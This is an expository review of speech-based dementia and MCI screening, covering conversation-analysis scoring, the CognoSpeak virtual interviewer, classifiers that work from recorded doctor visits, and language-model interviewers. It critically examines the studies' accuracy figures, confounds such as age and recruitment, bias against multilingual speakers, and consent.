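Conversation analysts transcribe speech in fine detail, including pauses and interruptions, and study how people respond to each other. In *Conversational assessment in memory clinic encounters*, Jones, Drew and Elsey (2016) compared patients at a Sheffield memory clinic who had dementia or a similar brain disease with patients who had functional memory disorder, whose memory problems do not come from a progressive disease. The two groups differed in how quickly they answered, whether they could handle a question with several parts, and how much detail they gave about their memory failures. For example, a man who can recount exactly where he was when he forgot his PIN shows that he remembers the event well.

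Reuber, Blackburn and colleagues (2018), in *An interactional profile to assist the differential diagnosis of neurodegenerative and functional memory disorders*, turned these observations into a 14-item scoring sheet. An analyst scores each item +1 if the patient's behaviour suggests a brain disease, −1 if it suggests functional memory disorder, and 0 if the behaviour is unclear or the subject never came up. One analyst scored 30 appointments, 15 for each diagnosis. At the best cut-off, the sheet identified 13 of the 15 patients with a brain disease and wrongly flagged none of the others.

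Two analysts then scored ten new patients without seeing their medical information. The first analyst's scores gave the right diagnosis for all ten patients and the second's for nine. Five patients had each of the two diagnoses, so κ between the analysts is 0.8. This is good agreement for a judgement about conversation, but one more disagreement would have reduced it to 0.6.

These cases were also relatively easy, because Reuber and colleagues left out patients with depression or an uncertain diagnosis, whom a real clinic has to assess too. The neurologists based their diagnoses partly on the patient's history, and the analysts scored recordings of the neurologists taking that history, so the diagnoses and the scores shared some of their evidence.

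### The same questions for everyone

The scoring sheet depended partly on what the doctor asked. For example, an analyst might be unable to score the item on who is more worried about the patient's memory if the neurologist never asked about it. *Developing an intelligent virtual agent to stratify people with cognitive complaints* (Walker, Christensen and Mirheidari, 2020) describes a computerised "talking head" that asks every patient the same questions in the same words. Patients' answers to it had diagnostic features similar to those in their answers to doctors, and were more consistent from one patient to the next, which makes them easier for software to transcribe and classify.

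Doctors often rephrase a question to help a patient understand it, which the fixed wording prevents. A patient who misunderstands the talking head may answer badly for reasons unrelated to memory. Walker and colleagues suggest that human doctors could keep the wording of the most important questions constant and adapt the rest.

### What the classifier produces

In *CognoSpeak*, Pahar, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe the system that followed, which later papers call CognoMemory. Users choose one of four animated interviewers, and a session takes about 30 minutes. The study used four of the tasks. Participants said what they had done at the weekend, described their school and how old they were when they left, named animals for a minute, and described the "Cookie Theft" picture, a busy kitchen scene common in speech research.

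The researchers tried two kinds of classifier. The acoustic classifiers use measurements of the sound, such as pitch and loudness, and learn from examples how much weight to give each. The language classifiers use a transcript. The best was based on DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, which converts the text into numbers. Training adjusts the model until those numbers separate the impaired people's transcripts from the healthy people's. Each of the four tasks produces a classification, and the majority decides the result.

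As with SB-C, a clinician cannot trace this result to a lost point the way they could with the MoCA. An answer to an open question may not even contain a mistake. For example, a woman might say that she went to a garden centre with her sister and then, after a pause, that they had lunch somewhere. The classifier compares patterns in her words with patterns in the training transcripts, without checking whether she really went to the garden centre.

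Even in animal naming, which has a conventional score, the language classifier uses the whole transcript rather than the number of animals named. The conversation analysts' sheet was easier to check because it had a space beside each item for the analyst's reasons.

### The 2025 results

The study had 126 participants: 12 with dementia, 51 with MCI and 63 healthy volunteers. Pahar and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They split the participants into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been tested.

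They report the results as F1 scores. F1 combines sensitivity with the PPV among the people tested:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

The best classifier flagged 51 of the 63 impaired people and five of the 63 healthy ones, so its sensitivity was 81%, its PPV was 91% (51 of 56) and its F1 was 0.86. The paper's F1 of 0.873 is slightly higher, probably because the researchers averaged over both diagnoses and all five test groups. The table gives the best F1 for each task.

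| Task | Acoustic | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| School | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Animal naming | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Picture description | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| All four | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The picture description alone did as well as all four tasks together, so the more conversational questions added almost nothing to the best result.

An F1 score also depends on the proportion of people tested who are impaired, which was half in this study. If 200 of a practice's 1,000 older patients were impaired, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 72% and an F1 of 0.76.

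It is unclear whether people or software transcribed the audio. The abstract says that people did, and the researchers chose these 126 participants because manual transcripts were available. But the results table labels the language features "ASR", for automatic speech recognition. Manual transcripts seem more likely, in which case the study did not test a fully automatic system.

The same group later compared manual and automatic transcripts in *PROCESS-2* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026), which released recordings of 400 people doing three CognoSpeak tasks: animal naming, naming words that begin with P, and the picture description. With all three tasks combined, the best F1 was 0.85 from manual transcripts and 0.80 from automatic ones.

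Better transcription may not explain the whole difference. Some manual transcripts mark pauses and label each speaker, including any relative or clinician who helped during the test. If impaired people needed more help, a classifier could use the helper's label as a sign of impairment.

### Age and recruitment

Healthy participants in the 2025 study averaged 59 years old, those with MCI 68 and those with dementia 76. If ages in each group followed a bell curve, classifying everyone over 60 as impaired would have been right about two-thirds of the time. A classifier can therefore gain accuracy by detecting age from the many clues in the recordings. Voices change with age, and retired people spend their time differently from people with jobs. The question about school is especially revealing because England raised its school-leaving age from 15 to 16 in 1972, so a participant who left at 15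 was probably in their late sixties or older.

*PROCESS-2* helps to check the effect of age because its groups have similar average ages, between 71 and 74. The language classifier still reached 0.85 with manual transcripts, so age cannot explain all of its success. The acoustic classifiers did worse than in 2025, with a best F1 of 0.62 for the three tasks combined. This drop would be expected if the earlier acoustic results had depended partly on age, but the participants and tasks also differed. The test group contained only 80 people, so all these figures are approximate.

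Differences in recruitment could help a classifier in the same way. Many of the impaired people in these studies came from NHS memory clinics, while many of the healthy ones volunteered through research websites. Pahar, Mirheidari and Illingworth (2025), in *Automatic detection of early cognitive decline using multimodal feature fusion and transfer learning*, analysed recordings from 1,639 people who answered all 14 of the interviewer's questions. The best F1, 0.83, came from the opening question alone, which concerns the person's motivation. If this question asks why they are taking part, a patient might mention a doctor's referral and a volunteer a wish to help research, so their answers would reveal how they were recruited regardless of their memory.

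Differences in background noise seem less of a problem here than in the Pitt corpus, where a classifier could predict the diagnosis from silence alone. The recordings in *PROCESS-2* had similar noise levels in every group. The weak acoustic results also suggest that the classifier got little useful information of any kind from the sound.

The choice of healthy volunteers as the comparison group may matter even more. Conversation analysis had separated brain disease from functional memory disorder, which is close to the decision a GP faces when a patient complains of forgetfulness. Pahar and colleagues also intend CognoSpeak to identify people whose memory problems have other causes, such as depression or anxiety. But healthy volunteers are easier to distinguish from people with dementia than worried or depressed patients are, so the 2025 results provide little evidence of how well the test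 would identify those patients.

### Clinical diagnosis as a training label

A classifier also needs a label for each person in its training data. In the 2025 study, participants recruited through the NHS had a clinical diagnosis. The researchers asked the others to take Cognitron, an online set of cognitive tests.

A clinical diagnosis draws on far more evidence than a speech recording, but it also depends on clinicians' judgement, which a classifier trained on such diagnoses learns to reproduce. If the clinics tend to miss early impairment in highly educated people, the classifier may learn to miss it too, and testing it against the same clinics' diagnoses would count those misses as correct.

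The diagnosis and the classifier can also rely on the same evidence. Memory clinics often ask patients to name animals, and someone who names only six is more likely both to receive a diagnosis and to be classified as impaired. A classifier trained on Cognitron labels may partly learn to predict performance on another computerised test. In either case, high accuracy can reflect overlap between the two tests as well as an ability to detect disease.

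Separating MCI from dementia is even harder, because the difference is whether the person can manage daily life independently, and a description of a kitchen scene contains little information about that. In *PROCESS-2*, the best F1 for sorting people into healthy, MCI and dementia groups was 0.59. The classifier correctly identified 6 of the 10 people with dementia, 16 of the 30 with MCI and 30 of the 40 healthy people.

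Many people who join through research websites report their own diagnosis, which may be wrong or out of date. Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026), in *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels*, tried to correct this for 720 people whose recordings they used for training. In the best method, they labelled anyone with a MoCA score of 17 or below as having dementia, 18 to 25 as having MCI, and 26 or above as healthy. For everyone else, they used scores on online memory tasks. People more than 1.5 standard deviations below the healthy average counted as having MCI, and those more than 2.5 below it as having dementia.

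The researchers then tested the classifiers on 150 other people with clinical diagnoses. With all the questions combined, relabelling raised the F1 from 0.72 to 0.83. They compared nine ways of relabelling on the same 150 people, which tends to exaggerate the best method's gain. But that method also improved results on three other sets of recordings, so the gain is probably real. Pahar and colleagues conclude that the quality of the labels limits accuracy more than the choice of model does.

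The new labels still depend on earlier judgements, because an examiner marked the MoCA and the researchers chose the boundaries. Under this rule, the average unimpaired person in the Framingham study would count as having MCI. Neither the MoCA nor the memory tasks measure independence in daily life.

### Healthy people who speak another language

Every participant recorded as belonging to an ethnic minority in the 2025 study was healthy, although ten people with MCI did not give their ethnicity. A classifier could therefore have gained accuracy by treating signs of another first language as signs of good health, but the gain would have been small because there were so few participants recorded as belonging to a minority.

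Larger studies found the opposite error. In *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers*, Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026) tested healthy people from Somali, Chinese and South Asian communities in Yorkshire. The classifiers wrongly flagged 28–37% of multilingual speakers, compared with 12–16% of people who spoke only English, even though the training data included other healthy people from the same communities. Speech recognition was not significantly less accurate for the multilingual speakers, so the errors seem to come mainly from the classifiers.

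*Assessing the Utility of Automated and Pen‐And‐Paper Cognitive Assessment Tools* (Illingworth, Pahar and colleagues, 2026) compared CognoSpeak with three paper tests in 200 healthy adults from these communities. Two of the paper tests, the RUDAS and the MCE, were designed for people from varied cultures. Trained community workers gave the paper tests, all in English. The table shows how many healthy people each test wrongly flagged.

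| Test | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| MoCA, usual cut-off of 26 | 47.5% |
| MoCA, cut-off of 23 | 19.5% |
| RUDAS | 3.5% |
| MCE | 2% |
| CognoSpeak, acoustic classifier | 17% |
| CognoSpeak, language model | 48% |

The language model, the type of classifier with the best results in 2025, did no better than the MoCA at its usual cut-off. It wrongly flagged only 12% of a monolingual English comparison group. The acoustic classifier's results were more equal across the two language groups overall, but it flagged 36% of South Asian participants in West Yorkshire and 5% of those in South Yorkshire.

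A uniform test can still be unfair. One of CognoSpeak's tasks, for example, asks for words beginning with P, a sound that Somali and Arabic do not have. One participant answered "book", "bravo", "bank", "bye", "balloon" and "pants". An examiner who knew this could make allowances or choose another letter, but the virtual interviewer gives everyone the same task.

This is the closest available comparison between CognoSpeak and tests scored by people, but it covers only false alarms because every participant was healthy. A test that never flagged anyone would have had a perfect result. The participants' average age was also only 50.

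### Missing comparisons

The university gives stronger figures in *Using AI and speech technology to transform the detection of neurological conditions*, its 2026 account of the project. It reports 87% accuracy and over 90% sensitivity in tests with more than 350 people, but doesn't name a study. The 2025 study also had an accuracy of 87%, but its sensitivity was 81%, and only its specificity, at 92%, was above 90%. In *PROCESS-2*, the three-way classifier flagged 32 of the 40 impaired people in the test group, a sensitivity of 80%. A conference abstract by Pahar, Tao and colleagues (2025) describes another set of 126 people, including 8 with dementia and 39 with MCI, which is also too small to be the source of the university's figures.

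None of these studies makes a direct comparison by giving CognoSpeak and a clinician-marked test to the same mixture of impaired and unimpaired patients, then checking both against an independent diagnosis. *PROCESS-2* does test whether speech can predict a person's MMSE score, which the researchers converted from the MoCA. The language models' typical error was about 4.1 points. Giving everyone the test group's average score would have produced almost the same error, so the models' predictions gave very little information about individual scores. Only 37 people in the test group had a score, and most of those scores were close together, which made them hard to predict.

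The university also mentions follow-up data from more than 40 people, but gives no test–retest results. Without them, a clinic cannot know whether a changed classification means that the patient has changed. *Development and validation of a self-administered computerized cognitive assessment based on automatic speech recognition* reports a test–retest ICC of 0.94 for CogMo, another speech test, which scores separate tasks. The researchers also marked CogMo's recordings by hand, and their scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the automatic ones. They could check the scoring this way because the answers could be right or wrong. For CognoSpeak's open questions, the nearest equivalent would be for conversation analysts to classify the same recordings.

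### PuntoTest

An NHS study of another speech test, PuntoTest, will include some of these comparisons. The test takes ten minutes on an iPad. According to the study's entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, *Can a speech-based tool improve early detection of memory problems in the NHS?* (2026), about 150 people aged 50 or over will take it at three memory services and one GP practice. They will also have an ACE-III, at the same visit or within the previous three months. The company behind PuntoTest is sponsoring the study, which was due to start recruiting in September 2026 and finish in December 2027.

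The study will include people who worry about their memory but perform normally on tests, as well as people with MCI, mild dementia or no memory concerns. This should make it more realistic than a comparison between patients and healthy volunteers. However, its main purpose is to find out whether clinics can recruit enough people and whether those people complete the test. The comparison with the ACE-III is exploratory, and the researchers also plan to use the study to develop PuntoTest's model further. If they adjust the model to fit these participants, they will need new participants to measure its accuracy fairly.

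The study does not use masking, so staff may know one result when they give or interpret the other test. Clinicians will also use cognitive tests, possibly including the ACE-III, to decide who counts as impaired. As with RoCA, close agreement with the ACE-III would show only that CognoSpeak can reproduce ACE-III results, including any marking errors. Each participant makes only one visit, so the study will not measure test–retest reliability.

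## Screening from recordings of ordinary doctor's visits

Patients spend half an hour with CognoSpeak's virtual interviewer, but software that worked from an ordinary appointment would take no extra time. Colonel, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic Analysis of Primary Care Patient-provider Conversations to Screen for Cognitive Impairment*, tried this with recordings of routine visits without any test questions. The study appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in JAMA Neurology in June 2026.

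The main group was 787 patients aged 55 or over at primary care practices in New York. None had a recorded diagnosis of MCI or dementia, so the study is closer to real screening than most speech research, in which impaired participants have usually already been diagnosed. The researchers also tested the method on another 179 patients in Chicago. Each patient took a MoCA straight after the appointment, and the researchers classed those with low scores as impaired. About one in five New York patients scored low enough to be classed this way.

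### From a conversation to a probability

The average New York visit lasted 30 minutes. The researchers cut each recording into 30-second segments, about 60 per visit, and ran them through Whisper. They used Whisper's internal numerical description of the sound rather than the transcript, as the Nuremberg researchers had done for the SKT, and averaged the numbers over each segment.

A second program, XGBoost, used those numbers to estimate the probability that a segment came from an impaired patient. XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of the trees before it. During training, every segment from an impaired patient counted as an example of impairment, even half a minute of the doctor explaining a prescription. Unimpaired patients were much more common, so the program could have done well by classifying nearly everyone as unimpaired. To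 prevent this, the researchers duplicated some impaired patients' segments in the training data.

The last step combines the probabilities for a patient's segments into one. The researchers tried the mean, the median and a formula that gives extra weight to the segment with the highest probability. The software flags any patient whose final probability is above a cut-off.

The best AUC was modest, at 0.733 in New York and 0.727 in Chicago. A long conversation may not help much, since *SpeechDETECT*, which describes another speech program, reports an AUC of 0.70 on clips of 30 seconds or less from people doing set speaking tasks. The comparison is rough because the two studies tested different people.

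### The same cut-off in another city

Colonel and colleagues made three versions of the audio. They left one untreated, silenced every passage without speech in another to reduce noise, and tried to isolate the patient's voice in the third. Each version had its own cut-off, used in both cities.

| Audio | New York: sensitivity | New York: specificity | Chicago: sensitivity | Chicago: specificity |
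|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 82.1% | 52.4% | 51.7% | 72.6% |
| Noise reduced | 83.4% | 44.4% | 68.2% | 63.6% |
| Patient's voice isolated | 83.9% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 73.6% |

The researchers preferred the noise-reduced version for screening. By these figures, it flagged about 61% of patients in New York but only about 42% in Chicago. It ranked patients equally well in both cities (AUC 0.727) but gave lower probabilities in Chicago, so fewer patients there reached the same cut-off. With untreated audio, the share of impaired patients the software missed rose from 18% to 48%.

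The study doesn't establish why. Chicago visits were about six minutes shorter, which could matter if the final formula gives extra weight to the highest-scoring segment, since longer visits have more chances to produce a high score. The rooms and doctors also differed. Whatever the cause, a new clinic could not safely adopt the New York cut-off. It would first need human examiners to give the MoCA to some of its own recorded patients, so that it could adjust the cut-off to the results.

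Even the Chicago figures may overstate performance. Colonel and colleagues chose the cut-offs to give a PPV of about 30%, but the preprint's main text doesn't say which patients they used. The PPV was 30.4% for all three versions in Chicago, but ranged from 28.2% to 31.1% in New York. This suggests they set the cut-offs on the Chicago patients. If so, Chicago was a fair test of how well the versions rank patients, but not of how well a cut-off chosen in advance would work.

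### How many flagged patients are impaired

The PPV follows from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, the share of patients who are impaired:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With the noise-reduced Chicago figures and a prevalence of 20%, the positive predictive value is (0.682 × 0.2) / (0.682 × 0.2 + 0.364 × 0.8), or 32%. At a prevalence of 10%, it is 17%. The table applies the same calculation to 1,000 patients.

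| Accuracy and prevalence | Impaired, flagged | Impaired, missed | Unimpaired, flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 20% | 136 | 64 | 291 | 32% |
| Chicago, 10% | 68 | 32 | 328 | 17% |
| New York, 20% | 167 | 33 | 445 | 27% |

The published figures are close to these. The 30.4% in Chicago is slightly lower than 32% because about 19% of the patients there were impaired. Psychiatric News' *Assessing Cognitive Status With Acoustics* (2026) gives 16% for a clinic where 10% of patients are impaired.

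The same clinic could have either prevalence, depending on how low a score has to be to count as impaired. *Rates of Undiagnosed Cognitive Impairment and Performance on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment* (Federman, Becker and colleagues, 2023) reported on 872 patients from the same recruitment project. Of these, 20.8% scored at least one standard deviation below the norm for their age and education, the definition Colonel and colleagues used, and 10.3% scored at least 1.5 standard deviations below it. The software might detect the lower-scoring group better, but the preprint gives no separate figure for them.

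A PPV of 32% is too low for a diagnosis. According to Psychiatric News, the researchers intend the software to pick out patients for a short test such as the MoCA. In the first row of the table, a practice would give 427 MoCAs instead of 1,000 and find 136 of its 200 impaired patients. If it chose 427 patients at random, it would find about 85, or about 50 fewer. The 64 impaired patients the software misses would get no test and might be falsely reassured.

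### What a MoCA label can and cannot show

These calculations assume that the MoCA results were correct. Trained research coordinators gave the test, with the usual room for disagreement over marking, and the software learned to predict their results. As with RoCA, every mismatch with the paper test counted as a software error, so the study could not have shown that the software was more accurate than the MoCA, even if it was.

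Taking the MoCA on the same day as the recording can make the software look more accurate than it is, because a bad night, a fever or a low mood can affect both speech and test score. For example, a man who slept badly might score poorly on the MoCA. He would be counted as a correct detection if the software flagged him because he sounded tired, but as a missed case if it cleared him because his speech was otherwise normal. A second MoCA some weeks later would help to separate lasting impairment from a temporary problem.

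The study also defined impairment broadly. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of the people used to set the norms will score at least one standard deviation below average. The study classed 21% of its patients as impaired, which is not far above that, so many of them may be at the low end of normal. Federman and colleagues say their thresholds show "levels of impairment rather than clinical diagnoses". They did not ask patients whether they had noticed memory problems, which a diagnosis of MCI requires.

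Other ways of deciding who is impaired give very different prevalences. In *Prevalence of Unrecognized Cognitive Impairment in Federally Qualified Health Centers*, a clinical team in Indianapolis diagnosed older patients using interviews, medical records and detailed testing, and found unrecognised MCI in 62.3% and unrecognised dementia in 12.3%. *Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) use in general practice for the early detection of cognitive impairment* classed 62% of its participants as mildly impaired, though their average age was about the same as in Federman's study. The patients differed in other ways, so the definition can't explain the whole gap. Still, a clinic that wants to estimate its own PPV has no agreed prevalence to start from.

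The proportion of patients labelled as impaired also varied between groups. Federman and colleagues classed 6.9% of White patients as impaired, compared with 26.8% of Black and 28.2% of Latinx patients. The rate was 32.8% among people with limited English and 19.9% among the rest. Chronic illness and social disadvantage may account for some of these differences, but the MoCA can also wrongly flag healthy people from minority groups, as it did in Yorkshire.

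This gives a classifier a possible shortcut. Ranking patients by ethnic group alone would give an AUC of about 0.64 on Federman's figures. Colonel's software wasn't given patients' ethnicity, but a voice can reveal an accent or dialect, and one standard set of voice measurements did no better than 0.64 in New York. Whisper's features did clearly better, so ethnicity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An AUC calculated separately within each ethnic group would show how much of the accuracy remains, but the preprint's main text doesn't give one.

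### The doctor's voice

A recording of a visit also includes the doctor's speech. A doctor who senses that a patient is confused may slow down, repeat instructions or talk more, and software could use those changes to flag the patient. Its result would then reflect the doctor's impression, which is the kind of judgement that automated screening is supposed to replace.

Audio with both speakers gave the best results, but the advantage was small. Isolating the patient's voice lowered the AUC from 0.733 to 0.729 in New York and from 0.727 to 0.701 in Chicago. If the isolation worked, most of the useful information came from the patient. However, the researchers used a separation method developed to split soundtracks into speech, music and sound effects, and it may have left some of the doctor's speech in the audio.

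A study of home nursing in New York found a larger effect. *Developing a Multimodal Screening Algorithm for Mild Cognitive Impairment and Early Dementia* (Zolnoori, 2026) reports early results from 114 patients, 55 of them impaired. Nurses spoke a median of 842 words per visit, and patients 589. A classifier that used only the patients' speech had an AUC of 0.76. Adding the nurses' speech and measures of the interaction, such as turn-taking and pauses before replies, raised the AUC to 0.86. One sign of impairment was that the nurse dominated the conversation.

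That gain could reflect patients' real difficulty in keeping up a conversation, which is easier to detect from both speakers' speech. But patients could enter the impaired group because of an MCI diagnosis already in their records, and nurses who knew of a diagnosis may have spoken to those patients differently. Zolnoori also warns that the interaction measures may partly reflect a nurse's own style or workload. The size of the gain is uncertain because the sample is small and the analysis exploratory.

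Research on depression shows that an interviewer's words can reveal whether a participant has the condition. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, trained some classifiers on only the interviewer's words and others on only the participant's. In a set of Italian interviews, one type of classifier had an F1 of 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participant's. In two American sets, the classifiers relied heavily on questions such as "Do you still go to therapy?", which an interviewer would ask only someone who has had therapy. On new interviews from one American set, however, the same type of classifier did better with the participant's words (0.68 against 0.53).

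*DAIC-WOZ* (2024), an earlier analysis of one of the American sets, points out that interviewers often adapt their questions to probe for symptoms. Doctors do this too, for example by asking a forgetful patient who looks after her tablets. Colonel's classifier worked from sound rather than a transcript, which limits this problem but may not remove it, because Whisper's internal numbers are meant for recognising words.

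Researchers could separate the patient's contribution from the doctor's by training one classifier on each voice. Zolnoori's equipment makes this easier because it records the patient and nurse on separate microphones. Liu and colleagues separated the speakers in the Pitt recordings using time stamps, which would also work here. If a classifier could identify impaired patients from the doctor's voice alone, the doctor's behaviour would be part of the measurement.

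Researchers should also test the software on doctors whose recordings weren't used to train it. Colonel and colleagues kept each patient's segments together when they divided the New York data, but they don't describe doing the same for doctors. A classifier could therefore have learned to recognise a doctor who had many impaired patients. The AUC held up with different doctors in Chicago, which is reassuring.

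The most informative check would be to ask doctors, before they see the MoCA result, whether they suspect an impairment. If the software identified impaired patients whom their doctors had not suspected, it would add to the doctors' own judgement. If it mostly flagged patients their doctors were already worried about, a written question to the doctor would be cheaper. Recording the same patient with two doctors would also help, because a doctor who speaks slowly and loudly to every older patient might cause the software to flag too many of them.

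### Opaque and explainable software

As with CognoSpeak, a doctor cannot find out why Colonel's software flagged a patient. The researchers did examine which features mattered in a simpler classifier, which used measurements of rhythm and pitch and had an AUC of only 0.607 in Chicago. In that classifier, more variable pauses pointed towards impairment and a higher pitch towards healthy cognition. The Whisper classifier may have relied on something else.

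In *WATCH-SS*, Pugh, Hill and colleagues (2025) tried to build a system that doctors could check. It predicts impairment from counts of filler words, repetitions, wrong words, vague words and pauses. Its AUC was 0.80 on descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture, but 0.63 on recordings of 24 real clinic visits, half of them by impaired patients. The confidence interval for the clinic result was 0.43 to 0.83, which includes the 0.5 expected by chance.

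Pugh and colleagues think patients' remarks during visits were too short and fragmented. A patient who answers "yes", "no" and "about a week" gives the software few chances to find a repetition or a wrong word. The researchers suggest doctors could add an open request, such as "Describe your typical day". This might work, but it would bring back a small test, and the doctor would have to decide how long to wait and whether to prompt.

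An explanation is also unreliable if the counts behind it are inaccurate. The simple word search used to count vague speech found nearly all the examples that human annotators had marked, but the annotators had marked only 3% of the remarks it flagged. A doctor who read that a patient's speech was vague could easily be misled.

### Untested patients and consent

The argument for passive screening, which uses conversations that would happen anyway, is that many people are never tested. Colonel and colleagues cite evidence that fewer than a third of older Americans have ever had a cognitive screening test, and that doctors relying on ordinary history-taking and examination miss up to 76% of impaired patients. A study of Medicare data from 2017 to 2019, reported in HealthDay's *7 Million Americans Have Mild Cognitive Impairment and Don't Know It*, estimated that primary care doctors detected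 about 8% of expected MCI cases. Software that misses a third of impaired patients could still help people who would otherwise not be tested.

The benefit of screening from recordings depends on what happens after someone is flagged. At a prevalence of 20%, about two-thirds of the people flagged would not be impaired, and each would need a MoCA and an explanation. A practice that can't offer the MoCA promptly would leave many healthy people worrying about dementia. The USPSTF's doubts about screening people without symptoms also apply to this method.

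Consent is harder for passive screening than for an ordinary test such as the MoCA, where patients know they are being tested. Participants in Colonel's study agreed in advance, but 60% of the 2,894 people whom coordinators reached by telephone declined to take part. Some may have objected to the interview or the extra time rather than the recording, but if refusals were nearly as common in practice, passive screening would miss many of the people it is meant to reach.

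Recording everyone by default would avoid this and is technically possible. *Conversational Speech for Respiratory Triage in Primary Care* used recordings of 514,377 visits at one American clinic network to predict respiratory diagnoses from patients' voices. A network with a similar archive could run a dementia classifier on it without patients noticing. But a patient who lets software record a visit to write the doctor's notes has not agreed to a dementia screen, and may not want the result in a medical record. Removing names from the recordings protects privacy in research, but a screening programme must be able to identify the patients it flags.

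Some of the people most likely to be flagged may have trouble understanding what they are agreeing to. In *Recruitment and Participation of Black Home Health Care Patients in Speech-Based Cognitive Research*, only patients with the capacity to give informed consent were eligible. This rule is sensible for research, but a screening programme would need a way to deal with patients whose capacity is in doubt.

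Zolnoori asked patients for additional consent before recording their visits, and also asked the nurses for consent, which matters if a clinician's speech affects the result. Federman and colleagues sent MoCA results to a patient's doctor only if the patient asked them to. A clinic could follow both studies by asking patients beforehand whether they want the screen and who should see the result. This would take some of the staff time that passive screening is meant to save, but much less than giving everyone a MoCA.

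## Language models as interviewers and raters

Colonel's software depended on whatever questions the doctor asked. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can conduct the interview itself and can also rate a transcript of the patient's answers. An interviewing model takes over giving the screening test, which is the first step, and some of the history-taking that a doctor would otherwise do later. A rating model takes over the marking. People still choose the cut-off, weigh the result and decide what to do next.

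As in clock marking, a language model needs only written instructions, called a prompt, to interview people or rate their answers, so it is quick to set up and change. Most other scoring software always gives the same answers the same score, but a language model can rate one transcript differently on two occasions because it usually picks each word partly at random.

### A voice agent in a memory clinic

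*Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease* (Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice agent built on Claude 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. Whisper transcribed the patient's speech, Claude composed a reply and a third program read it aloud. Dementia specialists wrote the script, which covered about 30 topics. Each topic had a main question and three or four follow-ups that depended on the answer. If a patient reported memory problems, the agent asked for an example, then asked about misplaced items and repeated questions, and then asked how long the problems had been going on.

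After watching a few patients, the researchers set the agent to wait through five seconds of silence for an answer, or ten for questions that needed more thought. A human examiner decides how long to wait case by case. The researchers also abandoned an early script of mostly yes-or-no questions because it drew very short answers, and they left its five participants out of the results.

Thirty adults with suspected dementia then spoke to the agent at a neurology clinic, 18 of them with an informant such as a spouse or adult child. Each also saw a dementia specialist, on the same day or up to three months later. The specialists interviewed in their usual way. The comparison covers the 24 participants whose specialist interview was recorded and whose specialist did not know what was said in the agent's interview. Two people, a neurologist and a trained annotator, did all the rating by labelling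 both transcripts for 32 symptoms.

The agent's interviews had a sensitivity of 80.9% and a specificity of 90.8% when compared with the specialists' interviews. The confidence intervals imply that the agent correctly identified 106 of 131 symptoms as present and 89 of 98 as absent. These figures exclude any symptom that was ambiguous or never came up in one of the interviews. The specialists clearly established 164 symptoms in their interviews, and the agent clearly established only about 65% of those.

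Breithaupt and colleagues also give higher figures, 83% and 100%, measured against a standard that combined both transcripts. They write that nobody reported a symptom to the agent and later denied it to the specialist, but a specificity of 90.8% means that such reversals happened about nine times.

Agreement varied widely by symptom. Among the 19 symptoms with at least five usable cases, sensitivity ranged from 25% to 100% and specificity from 50% to 100%. Most of the confidence intervals were at least 40 percentage points wide, so the study doesn't show which symptoms the agent tends to miss. A doctor would need to know this before deciding not to ask about symptoms the patient had denied to the agent.

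### Why the two interviews disagreed

The table counts the labels that the annotators gave to the 24 pairs of interviews.

| Label | Agent | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 204 | 164 |
| Absent | 366 | 124 |
| Ambiguous or unanswered | 90 | 74 |
| Past problem | 11 | 18 |
| Not discussed | 169 | 460 |

The agent's and the specialists' interviews differed most in how many symptoms they covered. More than half of the specialists' labels are "not discussed", compared with a fifth of the agent's. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the specialists spent a median of 25 minutes on the history, against the agent's 46, and chose the questions most likely to affect the diagnosis. But the gap remained for 21 symptoms that the clinic's own neurologists considered important. The typical one went unmentioned in 9.1% of the agent's interviews and 22.7% of the specialists'. When a symptom did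 come up, the answers were about equally clear in both.

Relatives serving as informants had withheld some of the symptoms that the agent missed. Patient and informant sat side by side, and some informants went along with the patient's account, then contradicted it when they saw the specialist. Some told the research staff that they hadn't wanted to upset the patient in an interview that would not affect the patient's care. Patients took almost three turns for every informant turn with the agent, but only about one and a half with the specialists. Breithaupt and colleagues plan to interview the two separately by telephone.

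The order of the interviews may also have put the agent at a disadvantage. It always interviewed patients first, so they had time to think about their symptoms, or ask their families, before they saw the specialist.

### DiAbot and the Clinical Dementia Rating

*DiAbot* (Alshamlan, 2026) describes a chatbot that asks the questions and rates the answers, following the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), a scale of dementia severity. In the official version, a trained clinician interviews both the patient and someone who knows them well, then rates six areas: memory, orientation, judgement and problem-solving, community affairs, home and hobbies, and personal care. The ratings are 0 (no impairment), 0.5 (questionable), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate) and 3 (severe). A fixed rule turns the six ratings into a global score on the same scale, with memory as the main category. For example, someone rated 1 for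 memory and for at least three of the other areas has a global score of 1.

In DiAbot, GPT-4o asks about the six areas, follows up vague answers and converts what the patient says into six ratings. A decision tree then works out the global score by checking a chain of conditions, such as whether the memory rating is above 0.5, and a clinician can read the path it took. Alshamlan divides the work this way because interpreting free-form answers requires a language model, whereas combining the six ratings follows a published rule. Using a language model for the calculation would add a source of error, since its output can vary, and would bring no benefit.

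This is sensible, but the step it makes transparent is the one that involves the least judgement. The tree reproduced the global score in 99.86% of test records from a large American study. A direct implementation of the rule should do at least as well, and Alshamlan says the figure does not measure diagnostic accuracy. The judgement in the CDR lies in the six ratings. In DiAbot, the language model makes these ratings, deciding, for example, whether a woman who has given up her bridge club has a questionable loss or a mild one. If a rating is wrong, the tree will still use it to calculate the global score.

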